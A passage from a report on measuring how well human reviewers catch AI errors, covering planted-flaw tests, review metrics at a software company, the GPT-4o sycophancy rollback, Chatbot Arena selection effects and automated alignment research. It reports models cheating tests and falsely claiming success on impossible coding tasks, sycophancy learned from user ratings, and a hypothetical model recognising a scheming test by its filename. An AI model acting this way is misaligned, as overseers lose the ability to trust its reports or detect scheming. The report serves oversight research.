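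Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved.

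People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of this gap is probably because people who found a defect then had to fix it. Successful participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), which fits with careful reading. Heart rate and breathing showed no reliable difference, and eye movements were not a dependable sign either.

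Few misses came from people who had done no checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the supplied checks, but in 23 of those the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases, a participant's targeted check produced evidence of the defect, such as a wrong total, but in 5 of them the participant didn't realise what it meant.

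Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups were very small. People who often gave AI agents long tasks did no better than those who rarely did.

The success rate rose from 27.8% in the first round (10 of 36) to 51.4% in the second (18 of 35). Participants made extra checks about 91% of the time in both rounds, but they recognised the defect more often in the second. By then they had practised and had seen which of their programs failed. One participant concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. The experiment can't separate the effects of practice, feedback and suspicion.

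A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Over the whole experiment, people resolved similar shares of silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). The 40% implies 14 successes in the 35 later tasks, but the two groups' successes add up to 13. One more success in the group of 11 would double its rate.

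The tasks were short exercises with little at stake, and some participants said they would have checked important work more carefully. The experiment also used one fixed set of defects, so it can't show whether reviewers miss more defects as models improve.

### Deletions, subtle edits and respectable-looking mistakes

A recent test of AI reviewers suggests that planted flaws are harder to find when they are made by deleting text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. A first set had proved far too easy, so Litvak made harder errors by deleting text as well as altering it. Seven of the 100 escaped every system, and all seven were deletions. One paper had lost its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. A deletion leaves no wrong sentence on the page, so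 a reviewer has to know what should be there. The test did not include human reviewers, but developers have good reason to include deletions when they test people, since an AI-written report could mislead by omitting failed experiments.

The share of planted errors that reviewers miss also depends on how severe the errors are. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors at three levels of severity into 30 astrophysics and machine-learning papers. A subtle numerical error might be a mismatch in the second decimal place, and a blatant one might be a set of percentages that add up to more than 100. Almost every AI reviewer found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones.

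A flaw can also be hard to see because it looks like good practice. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, made small edits to experiment plans taken from published papers, typically changing about 2% of the text. AI judges asked which of two versions was sounder often preferred the damaged one when the edit made the plan look more specific or conventional.

For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft wrong solutions to difficult science questions. They then asked experts, most with a PhD in the subject, to make the errors more convincing, so that they would fool even non-experts with time to search the internet. The experts changed 165 of the drafts and accepted 33 unchanged. Producing flaws of this quality takes skilled labour, which gives a developer a financial reason to settle for cruder ones.

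### Easy flaws and convenient tasks

A developer who wants a high catch rate can plant obvious flaws. If reviewers catch 19 of 20 such flaws and find the same 30 real ones as before, the formula gives an estimate of about 32 real flaws, with fewer than 2 missed. A developer acting in good faith can also plant flaws that are too obvious, as Litvak's first set of errors shows.

The main safeguard is to have the flaws planted by people who work outside the reviewers' team and whose pay does not depend on a good result. They should plant flaws at several levels of severity, including some made by deleting material, and write new ones for each test, because reviewers and their AI tools can learn the old ones. After the test, the developer should publish the flaws and the catch rate for each level of severity.

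Independent planters can also make a test too hard. A planter who earns a bonus for every miss may insert trivial flaws, or flaws that nobody could find from the material provided, which is why step 3 includes a second person. Ebadian and colleagues put their items through several automatic checks, and human validators still judged only about 86% of them valid. Some apparent misses are therefore correct judgments, as with a faulty answer key. Ebadian and colleagues also removed items that AI models had found easy, which deliberately lowers scores. A developer could do the opposite and quietly drop the items that reviewers found hard.

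A developer can game the choice of tasks in the same way. Without the two hardest tasks, the success rate in *Looks Fine to Me* would have been 51% (24 of 47) instead of 39%. The developer could even defend leaving them out by calling them unrepresentative. Random sampling from real work helps too, as long as the developer settles the list of tasks before anyone sees a result and reports every task separately.

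### Reviewers on their guard

People look harder for flaws when they expect to find them. *FindTheFlaws* contains an accidental test of this. Clinicians were judging GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions, most of which the researchers had chosen because the model got them wrong. After 149 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model was right on only 20% of the set. One clinician, who judged every answer, agreed with the model 69% of the time before the warning and 58% after it. The same clinician's own answers also matched the answer key more often after the warning, rising from 46% to 58%. The nine others, who shared the questions between them, didn't change. The researchers did not assign the warning at random, so the one clinician may have improved with practice, but it is plausible that a warning helps some reviewers and not others.

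A developer could raise the catch rate by announcing the test, or by running it just after a well-publicised failure. The second can easily happen by accident, because serious failures prompt companies to test their reviewers.

The remedy is to mix planted flaws into ordinary work at unpredictable times. Reviewers should know about this practice and agree to it, but they shouldn't know when the flaws will appear. The developer should log each planted flaw and remove it before anyone uses the work. It should also record how long ago each reviewer last saw a failure, and report results separately for reviews that came soon after one. It is better to wait until the end of the test to give reviewers feedback, because telling them about each miss immediately would make them more alert again.

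This method is slow. If one output in 50 contains a planted flaw, reviewers have to check 5,000 outputs to test them on 100 planted flaws. Planting flaws more often would be faster, but reviewers would soon notice that the work had become unusually bad.

### Better tools than the job provides

Tools can also raise the catch rate. OpenAI reports that its later AI code reviewer found more problems, with a smaller share of false alarms, once it could search the whole code base and run the code. A company could give such a tool to the reviewers in a test but not to its everyday reviewers. It could also give the test reviewers more time than the daily queue allows.

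To prevent this, the developer should place the planted flaws in the normal queue, where reviewers have their usual tools, deadlines and workload, and report results with and without AI help. An assistant trained on planted flaws, as CriticGPT was, may be better at finding those than real ones. In that case, using it would raise the reviewers' catch rate more than their ability to find real flaws. Having the flaws planted by people who have never seen the assistant's training examples reduces this risk.

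### Vague suspicions and false alarms

The last choice is what counts as a catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 39% of the silent defects, but they produced revealing evidence through targeted checks in 49% of cases (35 of 71), examined a relevant risk in 56% (40 of 71), and did some extra checking in 92%. A company that wanted a reassuring figure could report any of these as the rate of "effective review".

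Reviewers can also reject flawed work without knowing what is wrong with it. For the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked programming experts to judge arguments about whether a piece of code was correct. The experts scored 0.89 on F1, a measure of verdict accuracy on which 1 is perfect. But when an argument was flawed, their description of the problem matched the reference only 60% of the time. The match rate fell to 26% on a harder set of arguments that reached the right conclusion through bad reasoning. A language model did the matching, and some of the mismatch may come from experts who described the same error differently or noticed another real one. Even so, a developer would get a much higher catch rate by counting every "something seems wrong here" than by requiring the right reason.

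Rejecting a bad output for the wrong reason can still keep it from users, but it is weak evidence of good evaluation because the same reviewer may reject sound work on equally poor grounds. A catch should count only if the reviewer says where the flaw is and why it matters. The person who checks the comment against the record of the planted flaw should not know who wrote it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* explains that, during CriticGPT's training, the person who had inserted a bug also compared the critiques, which made it easy to tell whether one had caught the bug. But McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically overrated their own critiques, and they let nobody rate their own in the final evaluation. Publishing both a strict and a lenient count of catches would show how much the result depends on the scoring.

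The crudest way to raise a catch rate is to flag everything. In the CriticGPT study, critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone. A developer who reported only the planted bugs caught would miss that the teams invented fewer problems, and would reward whoever flagged the most problems, real or not.

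False alarms are easy to count if the test includes unaltered outputs. Suppose reviewers flag 18 of 20 outputs with planted flaws and 70 of 80 unaltered ones. Their catch rate is 90%, but they also flag 87.5% of the unaltered outputs, so they barely distinguish the two groups. Reviewers who flag 14 of the 20 and 8 of the 80 have a catch rate of only 70%, but they flag just 10% of the unaltered outputs, a difference of 60 percentage points.

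An alarm about an unaltered output may be correct, because the output may have flaws of its own. Zubeldia and colleagues ran every AI reviewer on unaltered copies of the papers and checked the resulting complaints, mostly with a panel of other AI models, instead of treating them all as mistakes. With human reviewers, independent experts should check at least a random sample of alarms. Confirmed alarms count as real flaws found, which also makes the numerator of the error-seeding estimate more reliable.

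A developer may have a good reason to accept a lower catch rate in a product people use daily. OpenAI prioritized precision over thoroughness in its later code reviewer, reasoning that people stop using a safeguard that is too impractical. But if the developer changes how readily reviewers raise an alarm from one test to the next, the catch rates are no longer comparable, so both reports should give the reviewers' instructions and the false alarm rate alongside the catch rate.

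## Evidence from everyday review, user ratings and public rankings

Evidence from ordinary work costs less to collect than evidence from planted-flaw tests. It includes how often reviewers overrule the AI, how long they take, which answers users like and how models rank on public sites. These records cover far more outputs than any experiment, but usually nobody knows which outputs were correct, so careless evaluators can produce the same reassuring figures as careful ones.

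### What reviewers' behaviour can show

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists conditions for effective human review of AI that writes and secures software, with an indicator for each. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes similar indicators for people who supervise AI agents. The table combines the indicators that come from everyday work.

| Sign | Warning | Evidence behind it |
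|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers overrule the AI less often than it errs, or less often as they tire | Earlier research on clinicians who ignored software alerts |
| Review time | Reviews get shorter while approvals hold steady, or complex work takes no longer than simple work | Earlier research on AI-assisted decisions, some of it under time pressure |
| Questions asked | Reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise | None yet: Mitchell and colleagues introduce it as a new proposal |
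| Judgment recorded before the AI's verdict | Reviewers rarely record one, or it almost never differs from the AI's | Earlier experiments in which deciding first made people less over-reliant on AI |

Neither paper reports a new experiment. The older studies make most of these signs plausible, but they don't show that any of them can reveal when reviewers of AI agents have stopped noticing errors.

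The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change. Ghanem compares it with the AI's measured error rate. Suppose an independent audit finds that 10% of outputs are wrong, and reviewers overrule 3%. Even if every override was justified, they caught at most 3 errors in 10. In general,

false approval rate ≥ 1 − (override rate ÷ error rate),

so here it is at least 70%.

The formula can be used to detect bad review, but not to confirm that review is good. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and two reviewers each override 100. One overrides 80 wrong outputs and 20 correct ones. The other overrides 100 at random, about 10 of them wrong. Both have an override rate of 10%, equal to the error rate, but the second reviewer's discrimination is zero.

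The comparison also depends on the audit catching errors that reviewers miss. If the auditors miss the same errors and report an error rate of 3%, an override rate of 3% looks perfect. Small samples can also mislead. If the AI errs 1% of the time, a reviewer who sees 50 outputs has about a 60% chance of seeing no errors, and therefore nothing to overrule. Ghanem's view that someone who never overrules an AI with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing doesn't account for this.

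Review time is harder to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that code changes from all five agents it studied were accepted faster, on average, than changes written by people. Changes from four of the five agents also drew more comments, so the faster acceptance may not reflect careless review. The agents' changes may have been accepted faster because they were smaller and more focused.

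Judgments that reviewers record before seeing the AI's verdict are more useful, because they separate what reviewers can see for themselves from what they accept on trust. Suppose an AI checker approves 1,000 outputs, and reviewers reject 60 of them before seeing its verdicts but only 5 afterwards. They have deferred to the checker in 55 cases, and auditing those cases would show how often their first judgment was right.

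Ghanem also proposes a way to measure whether people miss the same errors as the AI. The coincident-failure ratio is the reviewers' miss rate on the AI's own flaws divided by their miss rate on flaws that someone else planted. If reviewers miss 60% of the AI's flaws and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2. The ratio could also be high because the planted flaws were too easy to spot. Ghanem predicts that the ratio will be higher when reviewers see the AI's verdict first, and that, when there are many actions to review, checking a sample carefully will catch more errors than asking people to approve every action. Neither prediction has been tested.

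### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest record of everyday review under pressure. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a code base, and merging it adds the change to the main code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

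The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Company-wide volume had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
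| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

If 11% of pull requests had no human review in early 2025, the number without human review has since grown about ninefold. Yet the merge rate stayed essentially flat, according to He and colleagues, and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

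These flat rates could occur whether review is working or failing. In the invented example below, developers submit 100 changes, 10 of them flawed.

| | Sound review | Failing review |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes merged | 83 of 90 | 77 of 90 |
| Flawed changes merged | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Merge rate | 85% | 85% |
| Merged flaws that someone later notices and reverts | 1 of 2 | 1 of 8 |
| Reverts | 1 | 1 |

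The false approval rate is 20% in one column and 80% in the other, but the company's dashboard would show the same two figures for both. A revert happens only if someone notices the flaw, and people may take longer to notice flaws in code that nobody has read. They may also fix a flaw with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times against 1.8), but the data can't show whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code.

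He and colleagues also checked whether AI-written changes were soon followed by bug fixes. In the two weeks after submitting such a change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that short-term measures miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. Quality may also have held up because automated reviewers caught flaws that people missed, in which case human review could have failed without visible harm. To find out, the company could have independent engineers carefully examine a random sample of merged changes, including those that no person had reviewed.

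A company could cite the same data as proof that AI-written changes get extra human scrutiny. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. Both figures are compatible with the overall decline in review because they compare AI-written changes with other changes made at the same time, when people were reviewing both kinds less thoroughly than before.

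Public code shows similar trends and is similarly hard to interpret. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Bodkin and colleagues examined the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and found that people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so an organisation could report either result.

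They also found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen for all kinds of changes, which they think suggests that reviewers are paying less attention. Larger changes could explain part of the drop. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer who always left two comments on a pull request of median size would go from 57 comments per thousand lines to 33 without becoming less attentive.

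### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, partly because users had rated it well, but withdrew it within days. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

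OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. For this update, it added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence:

- Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
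- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Such tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, rather than hold it back on the testers' impressions alone, and later called this the wrong decision. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

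The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same signal as the training. Any flattery that users' ratings had encouraged in training would count as an improvement in the test. A larger test would have reduced the random error but left this bias in place.

The expert testers came closer, but their warning was vague. "Slightly off" would not count as a catch under the strict scoring suited to planted-flaw tests. OpenAI does not say how many testers objected, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If they feel uneasy about every update, their unease does not help identify the bad ones. The episode therefore shows that the testers raised a relevant doubt and that the company gave it too little weight, but it does not show that expert impressions are generally reliable.

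Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In an earlier statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's community forum).

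Mitchell and colleagues warn that a similar loop could arise in the supervision of agents, though they have not observed it. A tired reviewer approves confident plans that are easy to skim. If the developer treats these approvals as successes and trains on them, later models produce more such plans, and reviewers examine them even less. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers tire, but this check is also new and untested.

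### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models using votes from website visitors, who compare answers from two anonymous models. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. A high score shows that visitors liked a model's answers, but not that they could tell whether the answers were right. Developers can also influence the score by choosing what they submit and publish.

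*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from two million of these comparisons. The researchers found that some developers could test several versions of a model on the site under anonymous names, without having to publish every score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, compared with 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and submits its own models, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

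To measure the effect of private testing, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A developer that could publish only the better score would gain several places in either case, and with identical copies the gain would be entirely due to luck.

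Developers can also benefit from the data they collect on the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all test prompts, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received about 30%. They also raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A developer can therefore train a model to please Arena visitors without making it much better in general.

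Even an accurate score can mislead if a company releases a different model from the one tested. Meta advertised a high Arena score for its Llama 4 Maverick model, but the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it released for download. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences, and they revised their rules.

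The operators disputed *The Leaderboard Illusion*, saying it contained factual errors. They invited all developers to submit more models and argued that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because nobody else could test them. The invitation partly addresses the complaint about favouritism, provided every developer knows about it, but not the complaint about selection, since scores remain inflated if everyone may pick their best result. The site could publish how many versions each developer tested without naming the versions. Singh and colleagues asked for more, including that the site permanently publish every score and limit private versions, for example to three at a time.

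### Why the best of 27 scores too high

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model. Each gets a limited number of votes, so its score will differ from its true level by chance. The standard error is the typical size of this difference.

One version has only about a 2.3% chance of scoring two or more standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is about 46% (1 − 0.9772^27). The developer can then publish that version.

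The average score of the best version, measured in standard errors above the true level, is

∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*,

where *n* is the number of versions, φ is the standard bell curve, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single score falls below *x*. The formula covers every case in which one of the *n* versions scores *x* and all the others score less.

| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score |
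|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Singh and colleagues' identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and publishing only the best of 27 equally good versions would add about 21 points. The paper's simulations suggest larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the gain from picking the best is actual improvement and part is luck.

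New votes dilute the advantage, because luck in private testing does not carry over to later votes. If public votes outnumber the private ones nine to one and all count equally, the 21-point advantage shrinks to about 2 points. By then, the developer may have already advertised the higher score.

Picking the best of several versions can also inflate a score less when the versions are similar. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied benchmarks with fixed questions, where related models tend to get the same questions wrong and so have similar luck. In their examples, 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. The reduction may be smaller on Chatbot Arena, where each version gets its own votes. Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard,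 and found no statistically reliable difference in 391 of them, even before allowing for selection.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of evaluators. Suppose reviewers approve 40% of wrong outputs on average, and each test contains 100 wrong outputs. The measured false approval rate then has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points. A company that ran 27 such tests and published only the best would typically report a rate of about 30%, even though its reviewers had not improved.

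### Selection and intent

The evidence shows that a few developers tested many versions privately on Chatbot Arena and could choose which scores became public. Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' final scores, so they could not check whether Meta picked the highest, although Yang and Chen describe it as having released the best. Testing 27 versions does not show an intention to mislead, because developers commonly end up with several candidates for release, and Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for private testing.

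OpenAI has said which evidence it followed in the GPT-4o case. This proves that it chose between conflicting signals, but its own account is the only source for its reasons. It may have honestly believed that users were the best judges, or wanted a reason to go ahead.

At the software company, by contrast, He and colleagues looked for gaming and did not find it. Employees could have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the typical pull request got larger. Even so, people were reviewing a smaller share of the code, and the number of merged pull requests did not show this. So a figure can mislead even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Outsiders can correct a score for selection without knowing the developer's intent, but they need to know how many results the developer had to choose from.

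### Gaming the everyday signs

The easiest way to game the comparison between override rate and error rate is to set an override quota. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong and reviewers overrule 3%, always correctly. Their manager then requires them to overrule 10%, so they choose the other 7% at random. They catch about 3.5 errors in 10 instead of 3 and reject many correct outputs, but their override rate matches the error rate. An independent check of a random sample of overrides would show that only about 35% were justified.

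Minimum review times create a similar problem. If the approval button stays disabled for five minutes, the median review time will be at least five minutes, even if reviewers spend most of it on something else. Comparing how long the same reviewer spends on difficult and easy outputs is more informative, as is checking whether longer reviews catch more planted flaws. Companies also have to say what they are timing. The measure used by He and colleagues runs from the first human review to the merge, so it includes time when the change was waiting.

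A reviewer can satisfy rules about questions and early judgments just as easily, by asking the AI whether it is sure or writing "looks fine" before every verdict. Most of these early judgments will be right if the AI usually is, so the company should score them against audited answers, separately for correct and wrong outputs.

A company can also raise its reviewers' catch rate by routing difficult work away from them. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors in easy changes and 20% in hard ones, and there are 50 errors of each kind. They catch 50 of the 100. If the company sends changes containing 40 of the hard errors to automatic approval, reviewers see only 60 errors and catch 42 of them. Their catch rate rises from 50% to 70%, but eight more errors get through. A company may do this without meaning to deceive anyone, because automatic approval is an obvious way to clear a backlog. The company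 in He and colleagues' study began to use it late in the period, though nothing suggests that it singled out hard cases. The denominator should cover all AI outputs, including those that no person reviewed.

User feedback gives developers the most choice over what to measure and when. A developer can count thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences, complaints or how often people return, after a day or after a month. A flattering model may get good ratings on the first day but many complaints later. If the developer picks a signal after seeing them all, it is again choosing the best of several results. Outsiders can allow for this only if the developer publishes every signal it collected, including any objections from its own testers.

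Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that a company could use the data to judge its staff instead of helping them review well. Reviewers who expect this have a strong reason to produce override counts and review times that look good. They are less likely to game the records if the company uses them to decide when to reduce workloads or run a proper test, and keeps them out of decisions about pay.

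## Why good scores on checkable work may not carry over to uncheckable work

The main indicators all depend on someone knowing the truth. Tests of evaluators need known answers, planted-flaw tests need a record of the flaws, and sandwiching and the expert–non-expert gap need an answer key or trusted experts. The work that worries people most has none of these. If an AI system writes a long argument that its successor is safe to release, the developer can't look up whether the argument is right, and can only test its reviewers on checkable work and hope that their skill carries over.

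Some questions also should not be answered by experiment. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Jan Leike gives the example of whether an AI agent harmed someone during a long series of actions.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they often do about what a research paper implies.

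Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues focus on hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and which people systematically misjudge. Because the mistakes are systematic, a second opinion won't correct them.

*benchmarking real work*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that long software projects are full of fuzzy tasks, but that these rarely get into benchmarks because they are hard to grade. A reviewer's score on benchmark tasks therefore comes from a sample that is unusually easy to grade.

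### The argument about automated safety research

In a May 2026 paper, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Under the plan, agents and people would study the next model and estimate how likely it is that the model is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. The paper argues that this overall safety assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

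The argument starts from the claim that a safety assessment depends on tasks that are hard to supervise. Researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they measure substitutes, such as its behaviour in honesty tests. Somebody then has to judge how well the substitutes indicate whether the model would do serious harm, and combine many uncertain results into one estimate.

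Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science as evidence that experts can get such judgments wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because experiments kept testing its ideas. In alignment, an over-optimistic assessment could come to light through the release of a dangerous model. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the Institute's alignment team, calls tasks with this risk "unsafe to verify". The aether example shows that a whole field can share a mistake for decades, but not how often alignment researchers make one.

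There is better evidence that current models present flawed work as finished. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, according to figures Bowkis and colleagues take from the developers' own reports. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behaviour in ordinary use, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. But a developer can easily detect a false claim of success on a task it knows is impossible. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

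The rest of the argument is mostly prediction. Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find, partly because of optimisation pressure.

### What remains after training removes the errors people catch

Training on human approval tends to favour whatever evaluators approve, including errors they miss. This tendency is called optimisation pressure. An invented example shows how it could affect a catch rate.

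Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. Evaluators catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, which is 45 + 5 = 50 errors, so their catch rate is 50%. The developer then trains the model until it no longer makes any of the errors they caught. Five obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain. The same evaluators, with the same skill, now catch 4.5 from each group on average, or 9 of the 50, so their catch rate has fallen to 18%.

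The table shows the result of repeating the process and compares it with a set of planted flaws that is still half obvious and half subtle, as it was originally.

| Rounds of training | Obvious errors left | Subtle errors left | Catch rate on the model's errors | Catch rate on planted flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | 45 | 18% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 11% | 50% |
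| 3 | 0.05 | 36.5 | 10% | 50% |

The last column never changes because the planted flaws and the evaluators stay the same. If the developer used error seeding after the first round, it would divide the 9 errors found by 50% and conclude that there were 18 in total and that evaluators had missed 9. There were actually 50, and evaluators had missed 41.

The training in this example did some good. The model makes half as many errors as before, and the number that evaluators miss falls from 50 to 41. Real training could turn out better or worse:

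- If the model replaces every caught error with a new subtle one, it makes 5 obvious and 95 subtle errors. The catch rate is 14%, and evaluators miss 86.
- If the model becomes more competent in general and also loses some subtle errors that nobody caught, it might make 5 obvious and 20 subtle ones. The catch rate is 26%, and evaluators miss between 18 and 19.

The score on the planted set is 50% in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which one has happened. Planting new flaws modelled on the new model's known errors would help, but Leike warned in his 2024 talk that it is difficult to make the mix of flaws natural.

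Bowkis and colleagues infer optimisation pressure from how training works rather than measuring it. The closest measurement is Wen and colleagues' finding that false approvals rose after RLHF, but the dispute over their training setup limits how far that finding applies.

Leike's talk describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model only for correct solutions to grade-school maths problems, not for human approval. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution became less accurate at judging whether the model's solutions were right. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't guarantee that people can check the work. In another version, the model also had to convince a small checking model, while a rival model tried to pass off wrong solutions as right. People then judged solutions faster and more accurately, but the model ended up much worse at solving problems than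 it could have been.

### Unfamiliar errors, shared errors and arguments nobody can follow

AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as `scheming_test.py`, a name the model being tested can see. The model could then behave well because it knows what the test is for. A reviewer who noticed the name could fix it in seconds, but human researchers rarely make this mistake, so reviewers have little reason to check for it. The paper doesn't measure how often such errors occur or get past review, but the example does suggest a weakness in testing reviewers with flaws that people plant, since those flaws are likely to resemble human mistakes.

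Many pieces of evidence can also fail together if their errors are correlated. Suppose ten papers each find that a model is not scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how the model works, and all ten are wrong if that theory is false. If the theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten papers are wrong is at least 10%.

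Copies of one model share training data and internal parameters, so their errors probably overlap. Human reviewers share assumptions too. Nobody knows how strongly errors would correlate across a large body of AI-written research, and Bowkis and colleagues expect the volume of that research to make the correlation harder to trace. None of the main indicators directly tests for correlated errors, and a reviewer could judge each of the ten papers well but still combine them badly.

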